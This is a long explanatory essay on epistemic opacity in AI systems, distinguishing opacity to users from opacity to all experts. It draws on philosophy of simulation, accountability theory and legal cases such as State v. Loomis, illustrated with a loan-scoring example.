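# Opacity to users and opacity to all experts in AI accountability

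## What it means for a system to be opaque to someone

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a system is opaque to a person who does not know facts about it that matter for a given question at a given time. Philosophers of science developed this idea for computer simulations in the 2000s. Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists now apply it to software that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or writes text. The term "opacity" often covers two different situations. Relative opacity means that a system is opaque to one party, such as its user, while another party knows the answer or could readily find it. Expert-wide opacity means that no expert can answer the question today, even with full access to the system. The difference affects whom a court or regulator can ask for an explanation and how much explanation it can reasonably expect.

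Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a risk-scoring tool, bought from a software vendor, gave the application a bad score. The tool's learning algorithm has correlated earlier applicants' income, age and home address with whether they repaid. Four people look at the refusal. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, works through a similar case, using roles that Tomsett and colleagues set out the year before.

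The applicant, whom the decision concerns, wants to know what counted against them. It could have been a low income or a mistyped address, and without knowing which, the applicant can hardly contest the decision. The clerk, who operates the tool, has to know that it takes dates of birth in the order year, month, day, and that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The clerk can know this without knowing how the tool computes its output. The vendor's engineer does need to know how, because changing the tool's behaviour means finding the internal quantities through which it turns inputs into outputs. The regulator wants to know whether the tool has come to link a foreign place of birth with high risk, which might be unlawful discrimination.

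None of these pieces of knowledge can replace another. A printout of every number inside the tool would not help the applicant understand the decision, and the engineer could not use the explanation "your income was too low" to repair the tool. The engineer may also know the tool thoroughly without ever having heard of this applicant.

### A definition from the study of simulation

Many later writers start from a definition of opacity that came out of an argument about scientific method. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, answered that computational science had pushed people away from the centre of producing scientific knowledge. Before the 1940s, theorists had no way to automate the steps from a theory to its application so completely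 that they could no longer follow all of them. Then they began to run Monte Carlo methods (calculations that rely on random sampling) on electronic computers, and came to depend on computations too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

Some calculations were too long for one person even before computer simulation. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the human computers who produced mathematical tables for the decimal system during the French Revolution. Each needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could survey the whole and, in principle, check any part of it. The work was therefore opaque to the human computers but not to the mathematician. In the simulations that interested Humphreys, nobody can survey and check the work as the mathematician could.

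Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if, at t, there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Essential opacity is a stronger condition, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

The definition applies to a process, so someone has to specify where that process begins and ends. If it is the computation of the score, the engineer probably knows most about it. If it runs from the application form to the refusal letter, it includes the clerk's typing and the bank's cut-off for acceptable risk, about which the engineer may know nothing. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) favours the wider boundary. It assesses an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated it into its hiring, and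 treats "why was the candidate rejected?" as a question about a process, including its candidates, criteria and competition, rather than about an algorithm.

The agent is the part that people most often leave out. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) observes that people, sometimes including Humphreys, often discuss opacity without saying to whom the thing is opaque. He suggests reading such discussions as about a human being or a scientist of average ability. That is harmless enough for climate simulations, which are opaque wherever one sets the average, but for the loan it would erase the differences between the four people.

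The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) relays an objection from the philosopher Alvarado to defining opacity relative to an agent. Nearly everything is opaque to somebody, including bookbinding, so calling a technology opaque in this sense tells us little about the technology. That seems right, but it does tell us something about the person. The person's position is much of what matters for accountability, since someone has to decide, contest or judge without the facts.

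A system can become opaque to a user who once understood it well enough, even if the user has forgotten nothing, because their knowledge of it goes out of date. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss systems that developers keep updating, so that the same input yields a different output after an update and an expert user cannot say why. Perhaps nobody logged the change, or the record is in documentation that a clinician has no chance of reading during acute care, or it is too technical for the user to use.

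The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" causes the most trouble. Beisbart points out that if scientists divide a simulation into a few large steps, they can often inspect the outcome of each, and then the simulation is not opaque. If they divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The agent's own interests can't settle which elements are relevant either, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who did not care about it, such as a regulator with no interest in how a lending tool works. Beisbart proposes dropping the elements and measuring opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

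A person's role is a firmer basis than their interests for deciding what is relevant to them about a system. Zednik counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output, and lets the agent's task determine which elements can do this. Brännström and colleagues derive each role's questions from its rights, obligations and practical responsibilities, so a question belongs to the role even when the person filling it already knows the answer. By the same reasoning, a question would still belong to a regulator's role if the regulator had no interest in it.

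Zednik then sorts the questions with a scheme from David Marr's work on vision and cognition. A what-question concerns the function that maps the system's input states to its output states, such as which score goes with which entries on a form. A why-question concerns the regularity in the world that this function tracks. In a story that is probably apocryphal, a network seemed to have learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs, but it had learned to detect the weather, because all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine. Somebody could answer the what-question in full by listing the network's verdict on every photograph, and still not notice that the verdicts depended on the weather. Clerks mostly need answers to what-questions, applicants and regulators need answers to why-questions, and engineers are concerned with how the system computes its answer. Zednik therefore remarks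 that making a system transparent to several of these people involves examining the world the data came from, and may not require examining the system's internal workings at all.

### What training puts inside a neural network

The engineer has to open the tool, and what they find depends on how the vendor made it. A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If the bank's old software refused anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income, an engineer could find the line containing that rule, and perhaps the colleague who wrote it. A neural network also runs on written code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add. The output depends on the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as parameters representing the strength of the connections between a network's nodes.

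In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel uses a very simple network, the perceptron of 1958, to introduce larger ones. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. It could, for example, predict repayment from three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a job (weight 2), owns a home (weight 1), and missed a payment last year (weight −1). If all three are true of an applicant, the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which exceeds a threshold of 1, so the perceptron predicts repayment.

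The bank's records show that this applicant defaulted. Training means correcting the weights after such mistakes. With a step size of 0.5, the procedure subtracts 0.5 from the weight of every input that was present, leaving 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The same applicant now scores 0.5, so the prediction changes to default, while somebody with a job, a home and no missed payment still scores 2 and passes. After many rounds over thousands of past loans, the weights usually end up at values that nobody chose but that fit the records fairly well.

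Anyone can read a perceptron like this one because each of its three weights has a name. Larger networks stack many such units in layers, so most weights multiply the output of another unit, a number nobody has named. Training follows the same idea with more calculus. The procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error on the examples, then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce it. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but, as Zednik notes, they do not typically choose the weights. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies the company's language models acquire in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

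Anyone who has the weights can follow one application through the network, multiplication by multiplication, to the exact score. Creel grants this, at least for smaller networks. But an engineer cannot tell from the trace why the network classifies cases successfully, or how much each unit contributed. The abstract features that the network tracks also may not correspond to individual weights, and Zednik argues that in that case knowing the features would explain more than knowing the weights.

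Being allowed to examine a system is therefore different from knowing the answer. Black-box access is permission only to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access is permission to inspect a system's internals, such as its code, its weights and its activations (the numbers that its units produce for a particular input). The clerk has black-box access, the engineer has white-box access, and the applicant has neither, only a letter. The clerk could discover in an afternoon of testing inputs that reversing the date format makes the score jump, while the engineer, who can see every weight, may be unable to state the rule by which the tool separates good risks from bad.

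### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

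A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They knew the algorithm, but not everything that the code did with it. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal that a flip occurred. The engineers of a trained network can trace its calculation through the code and the weights, but they lack functional transparency because they cannot say what learned rule the calculation carries out.

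If an application was refused because a clerk typed the applicant's date of birth in the wrong order, the reason for the refusal lies in the data entered for that run. The vendor's engineer could not find the error by studying the network, however long they spent, but the bank could find it within minutes if it had kept the entries.

Creel also disputes the weight that Humphreys put on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and logs. Systems are hard to understand because of their size and the interaction of their many parts. Creel's scheme deliberately covers only opacity to skilled and knowledgeable people, and leaves out opacity caused by concealment or lack of training. It therefore describes what someone might not know about the loan tool, and has to be combined with an account of who does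 not know it and who was supposed to know it.

### Who owes an account, and to whom

That second account comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 work on the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor's account covers what it did, what resulted and, particularly after a failure, its reasons.

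Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because, without the possibility of consequences, an actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. On this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. A bank could publish its tool's code and weights on a public website without any forum having asked it anything.

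In the loan case, the actors are the bank, which uses the tool (the deployer), and the vendor, which built it (the developer). Each must justify its own conduct. The bank can explain why it bought the tool, how it tested it and what it told its clerks, even if nobody can explain the score. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply Bovens's scheme to automated decisions. They stress that the account has to suit the forum, since courts, auditors and members of the public need different things from it. They add that the trouble often starts outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in a designer's bad assumption, and that the people responsible may not have thought to write such things down. If they didn't, studying the model's weights will not recover what they decided.

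Opacity can damage the accountability relationship between a regulator and a vendor, whether it affects only the regulator or both of them. If the vendor knows why its tool penalises certain applicants and the regulator does not, an order to disclose may solve the problem. If the vendor does not know either, the same order produces a very large file of numbers that does not explain the score, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept an account of the vendor's conduct instead.

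The meaning of an opacity claim depends on who cannot explain the system, which people seldom specify. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), the literature has not sufficiently explained why, when, and for whom opacity is a problem. Schliesser (2026), who is more specific than most, writes in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that at the moment neither end-users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a large language model's output, and that it is not obvious that they always could afterwards. A clerk who tells an applicant that nobody can explain a refusal may only mean that nobody at the branch can. The vendor's lawyer may mean that nobody the vendor is willing to send can explain it, and the engineer may mean that nobody at all can.

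## Opaque to one person, to every expert, or to anyone possible

A claim that a system is opaque is easier to test in the form "agent A cannot answer question Q about system S at time T". Both A and "cannot" are easy to leave vague. People use "cannot" when someone merely does not know the answer and also when someone has no way to find it out.

With the bank's loan tool as the system, varying the agent and the strength of "cannot" gives six situations:

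| Who lacks the answer | They do not know it | They could not find it out |
|---|---|---|
| One person, the applicant | The bank's letter gives the reason for the refusal, but the applicant has not opened it. | The bank knows the reason and will not disclose it. |
| Every expert | Nobody has tested whether reversing the date format changes the score. An afternoon of testing would settle it. | Engineers can read every weight, but no existing method lets them state the rule by which the tool separates good risks from bad. |
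| Every possible knower of some kind | The vendor retires the tool, and nobody ever asks how it scored widowed applicants. | The bank kept only the score. Two different forms would have produced it, so nobody working from the tool and the surviving records can tell which one the clerk entered. |

The applicant faces relative opacity both when they haven't opened the letter and when the bank is silent, because the bank has the answer in both cases. A clerk who wonders about the date format also faces relative opacity, because an engineer could readily find out. The rule that no engineer can state is an example of expert-wide opacity. The lost form is an example of absolute opacity, meaning that no member of a stated class of knowers could ever answer the question, whatever access they were given. Here that class is the people and machines that have to work from what the bank kept.

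A tool can be opaque in all three ways at once, because each concerns a different question. Opacity to more people is not always worse for the person affected. Researchers may work out next year a rule that no expert understands now, while the bank using the tool may never disclose the reason for its decision.

In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) suggest that practitioners first ask whether someone is deliberately concealing how the system works, and then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If the experts do understand it, lay people probably don't because they lack something such as skills, knowledge or tools.

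### Essential and fundamental opacity

Humphreys's essential opacity already includes the stronger claim that an agent cannot know everything relevant, because of the agent's own nature. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (Boge and Grünke, 2019) discusses an example from particle physics, a network with five inner layers of 300 units each. A signal can pass through it along 300⁵ different chains of units, or about 2.4 trillion. If the vendor had built its tool this way, an engineer could check any single chain, but no human being could check them all, since that would take about 77,000 years at one chain per second.

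Boge and Grünke add fundamental opacity, where no agent of any nature can know everything relevant. They write the definitions in logical notation. Let R(i, X, t) mean that a piece of information i about the process is relevant to agent X at time t, and K(X, i, t) that X knows it at that time. Leaving out their extra term for the agent's nature, a process is:

- opaque to X at t if ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], so that X is missing at least one relevant piece at t;
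- essentially opaque to X if ∀t ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], so that X is missing at least one piece at every time;
- fundamentally opaque if ∀X ∀t ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], so that every agent is missing at least one piece at every time.

These formulas replace "X cannot know" with "X never knows". Boge and Grünke justify this by arguing that whatever is impossible never happens, but many things that never happen are possible. If an applicant dies without opening the bank's letter, they never know why the bank refused them. The formulas would then classify the refusal as essentially opaque to the applicant, even though they could have learned the reason by opening the letter. A definition meant to distinguish impossibility from neglect therefore has to keep the word "could".

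Boge and Grünke judge whether a process is fundamentally opaque by asking whether it would be opaque to a Laplacean demon. The name comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence vast enough to know the whole past and future. Boge and Grünke's demon is less powerful, but it can learn an algorithm's starting conditions and calculate vastly faster than any human. Given the data and initial weights, it could replay the loan tool's training correction by correction. Boge and Grünke therefore call the opacity of training contingent, meaning that it depends on the limits of actual human beings.

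That condition matters in practice because the final weights do not reveal the training steps that produced them. If the vendor did not keep the initial weights and the order of the training examples, the demon would not know which training run to replay.

Boge and Grünke propose two candidates for fundamental opacity. One comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment can reveal. The other, which they call model-opacity, concerns the facts about the world that a network has picked up on. They discuss an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who had a network sort simulated particle collisions by whether a hypothetical new particle was involved. In one version of the test, the network did no better than guessing once the physicists removed mass information from the data. In another, it kept some of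 its ability until they also removed information about the angles at which the products flew apart.

The network had evidently been relying on mass and angles. But the physicists knew what to remove because they had simulated the collisions from their own model. They would have no such guide for data from unexplored energies, and Boge and Grünke suspect that even the demon might then be unable to work out what the network was relying on.

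The corresponding question about the loan tool is why people in a certain district repay less often. Suppose the reason is that a factory closed. A demon that can only replay the algorithm cannot learn about the factory, but Laplace's original demon, which knows everything that happens, would know about it. So model-opacity looks fundamental only for a knower confined to the computation. It is also partly ignorance about the district, which the bank would have had even without the tool. Boge and Grünke leave the question open. In a later essay, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge denies that AI adds a new depth of opacity, since all three levels can occur without it.

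### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) proposes another set of three terms, also using the example of a refused credit application. Opacity is shallow when the bank tells the customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. Standard opacity affects experts as well, and Müller associates it with machine learning. Deep opacity is opacity that no expert could remove, even with their best efforts.

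Shallow opacity is a form of relative opacity, and standard opacity is roughly expert-wide opacity. The match is rough because Müller describes standard opacity both as something an expert analyst can overcome and as a limit on what experts can know even after research. On the second description, standard opacity already includes things experts cannot know, so deep opacity must differ from it in some other way.

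Müller's examples of deep opacity are mostly about data, such as whether a dataset is anonymous or what information anyone could derive from it. Suppose a bank publishes its loan records without names. An analyst can establish what a particular method extracts from them, but not what a future method might extract or what might emerge when someone combines them with another dataset. For example, a rare nationality in the records could be enough to identify a person when someone compares them with a second list.

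Deep opacity concerns an open-ended set of methods and datasets, many of which do not exist yet. It therefore does not fit on the same scale as essential and fundamental opacity, which concern who could know how a process works. An engineer could understand every weight in the loan tool and still be unable to say what its training data might one day reveal. The chapter's abstract blurs this distinction by describing deep opacity as analysts' inability to know what the system might do.

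We cannot know what future methods will find in the bank's ordinary records, but for some data we can prove a limit in advance. Müller's own outlook covers differential privacy, a family of techniques that add calculated noise to data to guarantee a limit on what anyone can learn about an individual. Suppose the bank asks customers whether they have ever missed a repayment, and each tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the others answer yes or no at random. Somebody who has missed a repayment then says yes with probability 3/4, and somebody who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. A recorded "yes" can therefore multiply the odds that the person missed a repayment by three at most. That limit holds even for methods nobody has invented yet, as long as the coin toss stays secret.

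### Checking the steps and understanding them

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to make Humphreys's definition more exact. They begin with a puzzle from mathematics. Mathematicians prove statements about all natural numbers, though nobody can inspect every one, so they need methods they can trust beyond the cases they have seen. Computer simulations raise a similar worry because they involve more steps than a person can go through.

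They first treat the process as a justification, a chain of steps that leads from premises to a conclusion, so the relevant elements are the steps of that chain. They then divide "knowing" the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them. An agent can survey a justification if it has finite length and the agent can check it in finite time, with the agent's capacities determining how much time and length is too much. A process is opaque to X at t if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps". Read strictly, the "and" requires both failures, but in their explanation, either one is enough. Otherwise the tool wouldn't be opaque to the vendor's engineer, who has access to every multiplication in it but can't check them all.

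What counts as a step depends on what the agent already knows. Durán and Formanek imagine someone who understands a computer's basic circuits and writes a program that only displays a greeting. This person can justify the program's whole run because they can treat how the circuits work as settled.

They are also more explicit than Humphreys about what "impossible" means. They settle for a common-sense reading, in which people have limited time, space and mental capacity. The word cannot mean logically impossible, since the idea of someone checking a trillion steps contains no contradiction. Appealing to an agent's essence would require a theory of essences, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. On the common-sense reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, though Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing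 the results if the process is reliable.

Beisbart accepts that this answers two of his complaints about Humphreys, who had not made clear which elements are relevant or what it takes to know one. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct, and Durán and Formanek choose the last of these. But Beisbart objects that they have merely redescribed verification, the task of making sure that a program solves its equations correctly, and that checking the steps does not remove opacity anyway.

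His example is a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and rose above 1 at the next, but not that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. Nor can she say what would have happened if a step had gone differently. She resembles the engineer who can trace an applicant's score through the loan tool without knowing why it came out so high.

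Boge and Grünke's demon is in a similar position. They concede in a footnote that it would not gain insight merely by executing the algorithm, although they think being able to scrutinise every step would give it an excellent basis for understanding. The demon test therefore shows that the steps can be known, but leaves some doubt about whether someone who knew them would understand why the algorithm produced its output.

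Susan could change an input and run the program again, but Beisbart objects that this takes a lot of computing time. A low-resolution version of the Met Office climate model, his example, needed about four hours of processor time for each simulated month on one type of chip. The loan tool takes far less, and a clerk can enter a higher income and see the new score at once. By Beisbart's own standard, the tool is therefore much less opaque than the climate model on the question of what a different income would have done. The clerk still could not learn from repeated runs why income matters more for one applicant than for another.

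Beisbart measures opacity by how hard it is for average scientists who have built a system and run it for the first time to know and understand why the outcome arose. On this view, the applicant with the unopened letter lacks knowledge but does not face opacity, because nothing prevents the applicant from reading it. Beisbart also avoids defining opacity as impossibility, since nobody could then overcome it.

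Writing for the blog Crooked Timber (2026), Schliesser suggests modelling opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the cost of checking how it came about, while allowing that some opacity may not be practical in this way. For example, a bank may tell an applicant that it cannot explain why it refused a £500 loan, when in fact it could but will not pay for the week of an engineer's time this would take. A regulator could reasonably ask the bank to pay for the explanation.

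### Degrees, causes and the word "absolute"

If opacity is a matter of difficulty, it comes in degrees, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) that Humphreys's definitions allow for this. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or become less opaque to the same person over time. When a process is essentially opaque to someone, their capacities limit how far that opacity can fall. An engineer who studies the loan tool for six months may come to understand far more of it, but no amount of study will let them check 2.4 trillion chains.

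San Pedro assumes that an agent's nature stays fixed, whereas Boge and Grünke allow it to change. On their account, people might reduce the minimum opacity they face by altering themselves, for instance with brain implants, though Boge and Grünke regard this as science fiction for now.

San Pedro also raises the possibility that people could transform a process into a less opaque one. The vendor might replace its network with a table that awards points for income, employment and past repayments. Future applicants could then see how they lost points, but the table would not explain why the network had refused earlier applicants.

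Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to explaining opacity through the agent at all, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes with them. Alvarado calls such cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent". The lost application form seems to be a good example, because the bank did not keep it and more training for the engineer would not recover it.

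Alvarado's point about causes is persuasive, but it does not follow that opacity can exist without reference to any knower. Opacity may result from how something was built or managed, but it is still opacity to particular people. The bank's record-keeping explains why the form is gone, for example, but a clerk who remembers typing it still knows what it contained. Mann and colleagues regard a deep neural network as objectively more opaque than a set of hand-coded rules, but they also accept that a system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a lay person.

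"Absolute opacity" makes sense in the same way, as a relation between a question and every member of a class, much as "unclimbable" relates a wall to every climber of some kind. The class has to be stated because the answer changes with it, and nothing is absolutely opaque if the class includes an all-knowing being. Someone who has only the tool and the surviving records cannot recover the form, but the clerk with a good memory could, and so could Laplace's original demon, which would know what the clerk had typed.

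A claim of absolute opacity also needs an argument that covers every future attempt. The lost form meets this requirement because two different forms lead to the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one the clerk entered. The engineers' failure to state the tool's rule is only evidence that the rule is opaque to all experts now. Somebody could still find a better method.

### A team that knows what no member knows

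The definitions so far mostly treat A as one person at a time, but people build and run software in teams. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant it would have accepted a month earlier. A data engineer at the vendor knows that an update merged two postal districts. Another engineer knows that this raised the risk scores of people in one of them by 0.1. The bank's risk manager knows that the bank lowered the highest score it accepts from 0.80 to 0.75. The applicant's score rose from 0.694 to 0.794. Neither change alone would have led to a refusal, since 0.794 is below the old limit and 0.694 is below the new one. Somebody knows each fact needed to explain the refusal, but nobody can explain it because no one person knows them all.

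If X stands for individuals, Boge and Grünke's formulas don't distinguish knowledge scattered among several people from knowledge that nobody has. A process counts as opaque to everyone if each person is missing some piece, even if each is missing a different one. The difference matters to the applicant, because a meeting could bring scattered knowledge together.

One solution is to count the team as the agent. Humphreys already had groups as well as individuals in mind. Boge and Grünke think collaboration lets each member of a skilled group understand a great deal, though they do not want to say that the collective as such achieves transparency. Their example is the simulation software of ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Some 250,000 lines of code come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and the physicists also have manuals and daily automatic tests. Mann and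 colleagues are less hopeful about the individual. They write that collaboration may make a system more transparent overall while a member still lacks the expertise to assess what colleagues contributed.

The useful test for accountability is whether the team can produce the answer when asked. If the three employees can meet, or a log records all three facts, the refusal is opaque only to the applicant. If they work for firms that do not share records, and none of them knows that the others hold part of the answer, then in practice nobody can give the applicant an explanation. Anyone who does eventually explain the refusal will have to take parts of the explanation on trust, which is normal among experts. Boge and Grünke recall that the physicist Richard Feynman privately admitted he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs, which put Feynman's own diagrams on a rigorous footing.

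A team can also lose knowledge. Mann and colleagues give the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use although the last generation of its programmers is retiring. If the vendor's data engineer leaves without writing down that the districts were merged, the refusal may become opaque to every remaining expert, even though the tool has not changed.

### An answer that no human can check

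Suppose an AI system examines the loan tool and reports that the tool raises the risk score of self-employed people who have moved house within the past year, but no human can follow the analysis behind the report. Does an expert now know the answer?

Boge and Grünke say Humphreys meant his definition to cover non-human agents, but they limit their own paper to humans. If the AI counts as an agent and its report is correct, the question is no longer opaque to every agent. But the bank is hardly better off if it cannot tell whether the report is correct.

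Mathematicians faced a similar problem with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through in a reasonable time. Beisbart recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable, while Paul Teller answered that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with a computer's help. On Teller's view, the computer is a tool that humans use to gain knowledge. Beisbart leaves open whether we should sometimes count a combined system of people and machines as the knower.

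Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms argued that trusting a simulation is like trusting expert testimony, which people may accept without seeing all the expert's reasoning, as long as they have no particular reason for doubt. Alvarado (2020) rejects this comparison in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, arguing that trust by default is appropriate for memory, perception and ordinary conversation because people could know very little without them. Science was already producing knowledge before simulations arrived, so scientists have to justify their confidence in simulations as they would with any other instrument, through calibration, error estimates and comparison with evidence. Otherwise, Alvarado argues, they would be relying on a simulation much as worshippers rely on an oracle.

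Unlike the simulations Alvarado had in mind, a language model can answer objections to its report on the loan tool, and it may do so more fluently than the vendor's engineer could. Alvarado's demand for independent evidence still applies, because fluency makes the model seem more like an expert but is not evidence that the report is right.

How much evidence people can gather depends on what the AI has reported. A clerk can easily test the claim about house moves by submitting pairs of forms for self-employed applicants that differ only in the date of the last move, and checking whether the scores differ as predicted. If they do, the bank has good reason to believe the report without following the analysis behind it, and the question is no longer opaque to its experts. If the AI instead reported that no combination of entries will ever make the tool penalise a foreign place of birth, the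 clerk could test forms for years without covering every combination. The bank would need a proof that it could check independently, or a record of the AI's accuracy on similar questions whose answers people already knew.

It therefore seems better to treat the AI as an instrument that experts use than as one of the experts. The bank can give a regulator the report as evidence, but someone at the bank will have to explain why they believed it.

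## Why users cannot see what the vendor can

A vendor may know why its tool refused an applicant when the applicant does not. The vendor may be withholding the explanation. The applicant may already have it, but as a page of statistics they cannot read. Or it may have got lost between the vendor, the bank and the branch because nobody wrote it down or sent it on. A court order to disclose helps only if somebody is withholding the explanation.

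### Secrecy, lack of training and missing records

The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three types of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is intentional secrecy by companies or governments. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third comes from machine learning itself, where a model optimises over so many variables at once that its workings do not match the way people reason and explain. The first two make a system opaque to some people but not others, while the third can make it opaque to all experts.

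*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) matches legal remedies to similar causes of opacity. If a company treats its system as proprietary, a court can order it to disclose the information. If a system is so complex that only specialists can follow it, perhaps because different people have added to it over the years, a court can call an expert, as courts do in many other fields. Neither remedy works for what Chesterman calls natural opacity, as in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. For such systems, he sees a choice between inventing new kinds of explanation, accepting some decisions without one, and keeping machines out of the decision. Doctors accept drugs that work for unknown reasons if clinical trials go well, but a legal decision usually has to come with reasons about the particular case.

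If a vendor refuses to release its formula, an applicant may need both an order to disclose it and a statistician to analyse it, since most applicants could do little with the formula on their own.

Missing records can defeat both remedies. The bank cannot obey an order to produce an application form it did not keep, and employees who each know part of an answer may never combine what they know. The bank could reduce both problems by storing each applicant's entries and having the vendor send the main reasons with each score, but it may be unable to do this after the refusal.

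### A prison sentence and a secret formula

Eric Loomis was sentenced partly on the basis of a risk assessment whose method was secret. In February 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested him after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment with COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to predict, on a scale from one to ten, how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the assessment, which he said had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

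Loomis could see his scores and check the answers he had given, but he could not see how the program combined those answers, because its developer, now called Equivant, regarded the formula as a trade secret. The formula was probably not hard to explain. Chesterman reports that, according to the company's manual, the score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. A statistician with the weights could have told Loomis which facts about him had raised his score most.

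Loomis appealed, arguing that the sentencing court had violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but held that it was enough that Loomis could verify his answers. It added that the judge had not relied on anything hidden from Loomis, since the judge did not know how the program reached the score either.

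That is a poor answer to a complaint about accountability, because a judge has to give reasons for a sentence and this judge could not give the reasons behind part of the evidence. It would be a good answer if Loomis had complained that the judge was keeping evidence from him. Secrecy also made it harder for Loomis to prove his other points. He objected that COMPAS took his gender into account, and the court replied that he had not shown that gender influenced his sentence. Yet the court had acknowledged that nobody in the case could be sure how COMPAS used gender, because the formula was secret.

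The court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score was "not determinative". It also required future presentence reports with a COMPAS score to include written cautions for the judge that the company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors, that nobody has completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population, that researchers in some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The chief justice added that judges may consider such scores but must not rely on them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

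A judge who reads the cautions learns that the score may be too high for some defendants, but still cannot tell whether it is too high for this one. Judges may also be tempted to use the score anyway. Chesterman cites a Canadian survey in which many lawyers and judges did not think such tools especially reliable but liked them partly because they reduced the risk of personal blame. The court could have barred judges from using the score unless the company disclosed the formula. A Californian appeal court did something similar in *People v. Fortin* (2017), when it excluded a program's results partly because the developer would not share its formula with other scientists.

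### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

Disclosure can be useful even if it leaves out the algorithm. The American insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run alternative to the public health insurance that mainly covers older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth let the program override doctors and told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of its predictions. They also allege that employees refused requests from patients and doctors for the program's reports, calling the information proprietary. UnitedHealth denies all of these allegations.

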